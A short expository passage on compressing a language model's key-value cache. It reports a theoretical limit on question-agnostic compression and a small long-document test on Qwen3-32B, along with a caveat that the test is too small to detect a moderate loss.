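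Haverbeck and colleagues also prove that when attention can be this selective, no compressor that doesn't know the question can improve on random sampling's guarantee by more than a constant factor. Real documents are often easier to compress than the worst case. On 108 multiple-choice questions about very long texts, Qwen3-32B answered 40 correctly with its full cache and 37 after random sampling had removed 95% of the entries. A method that grouped similar entries before sampling also got 40. With four options per question, guessing would get about 27 right, so this test could not have detected a moderate loss.
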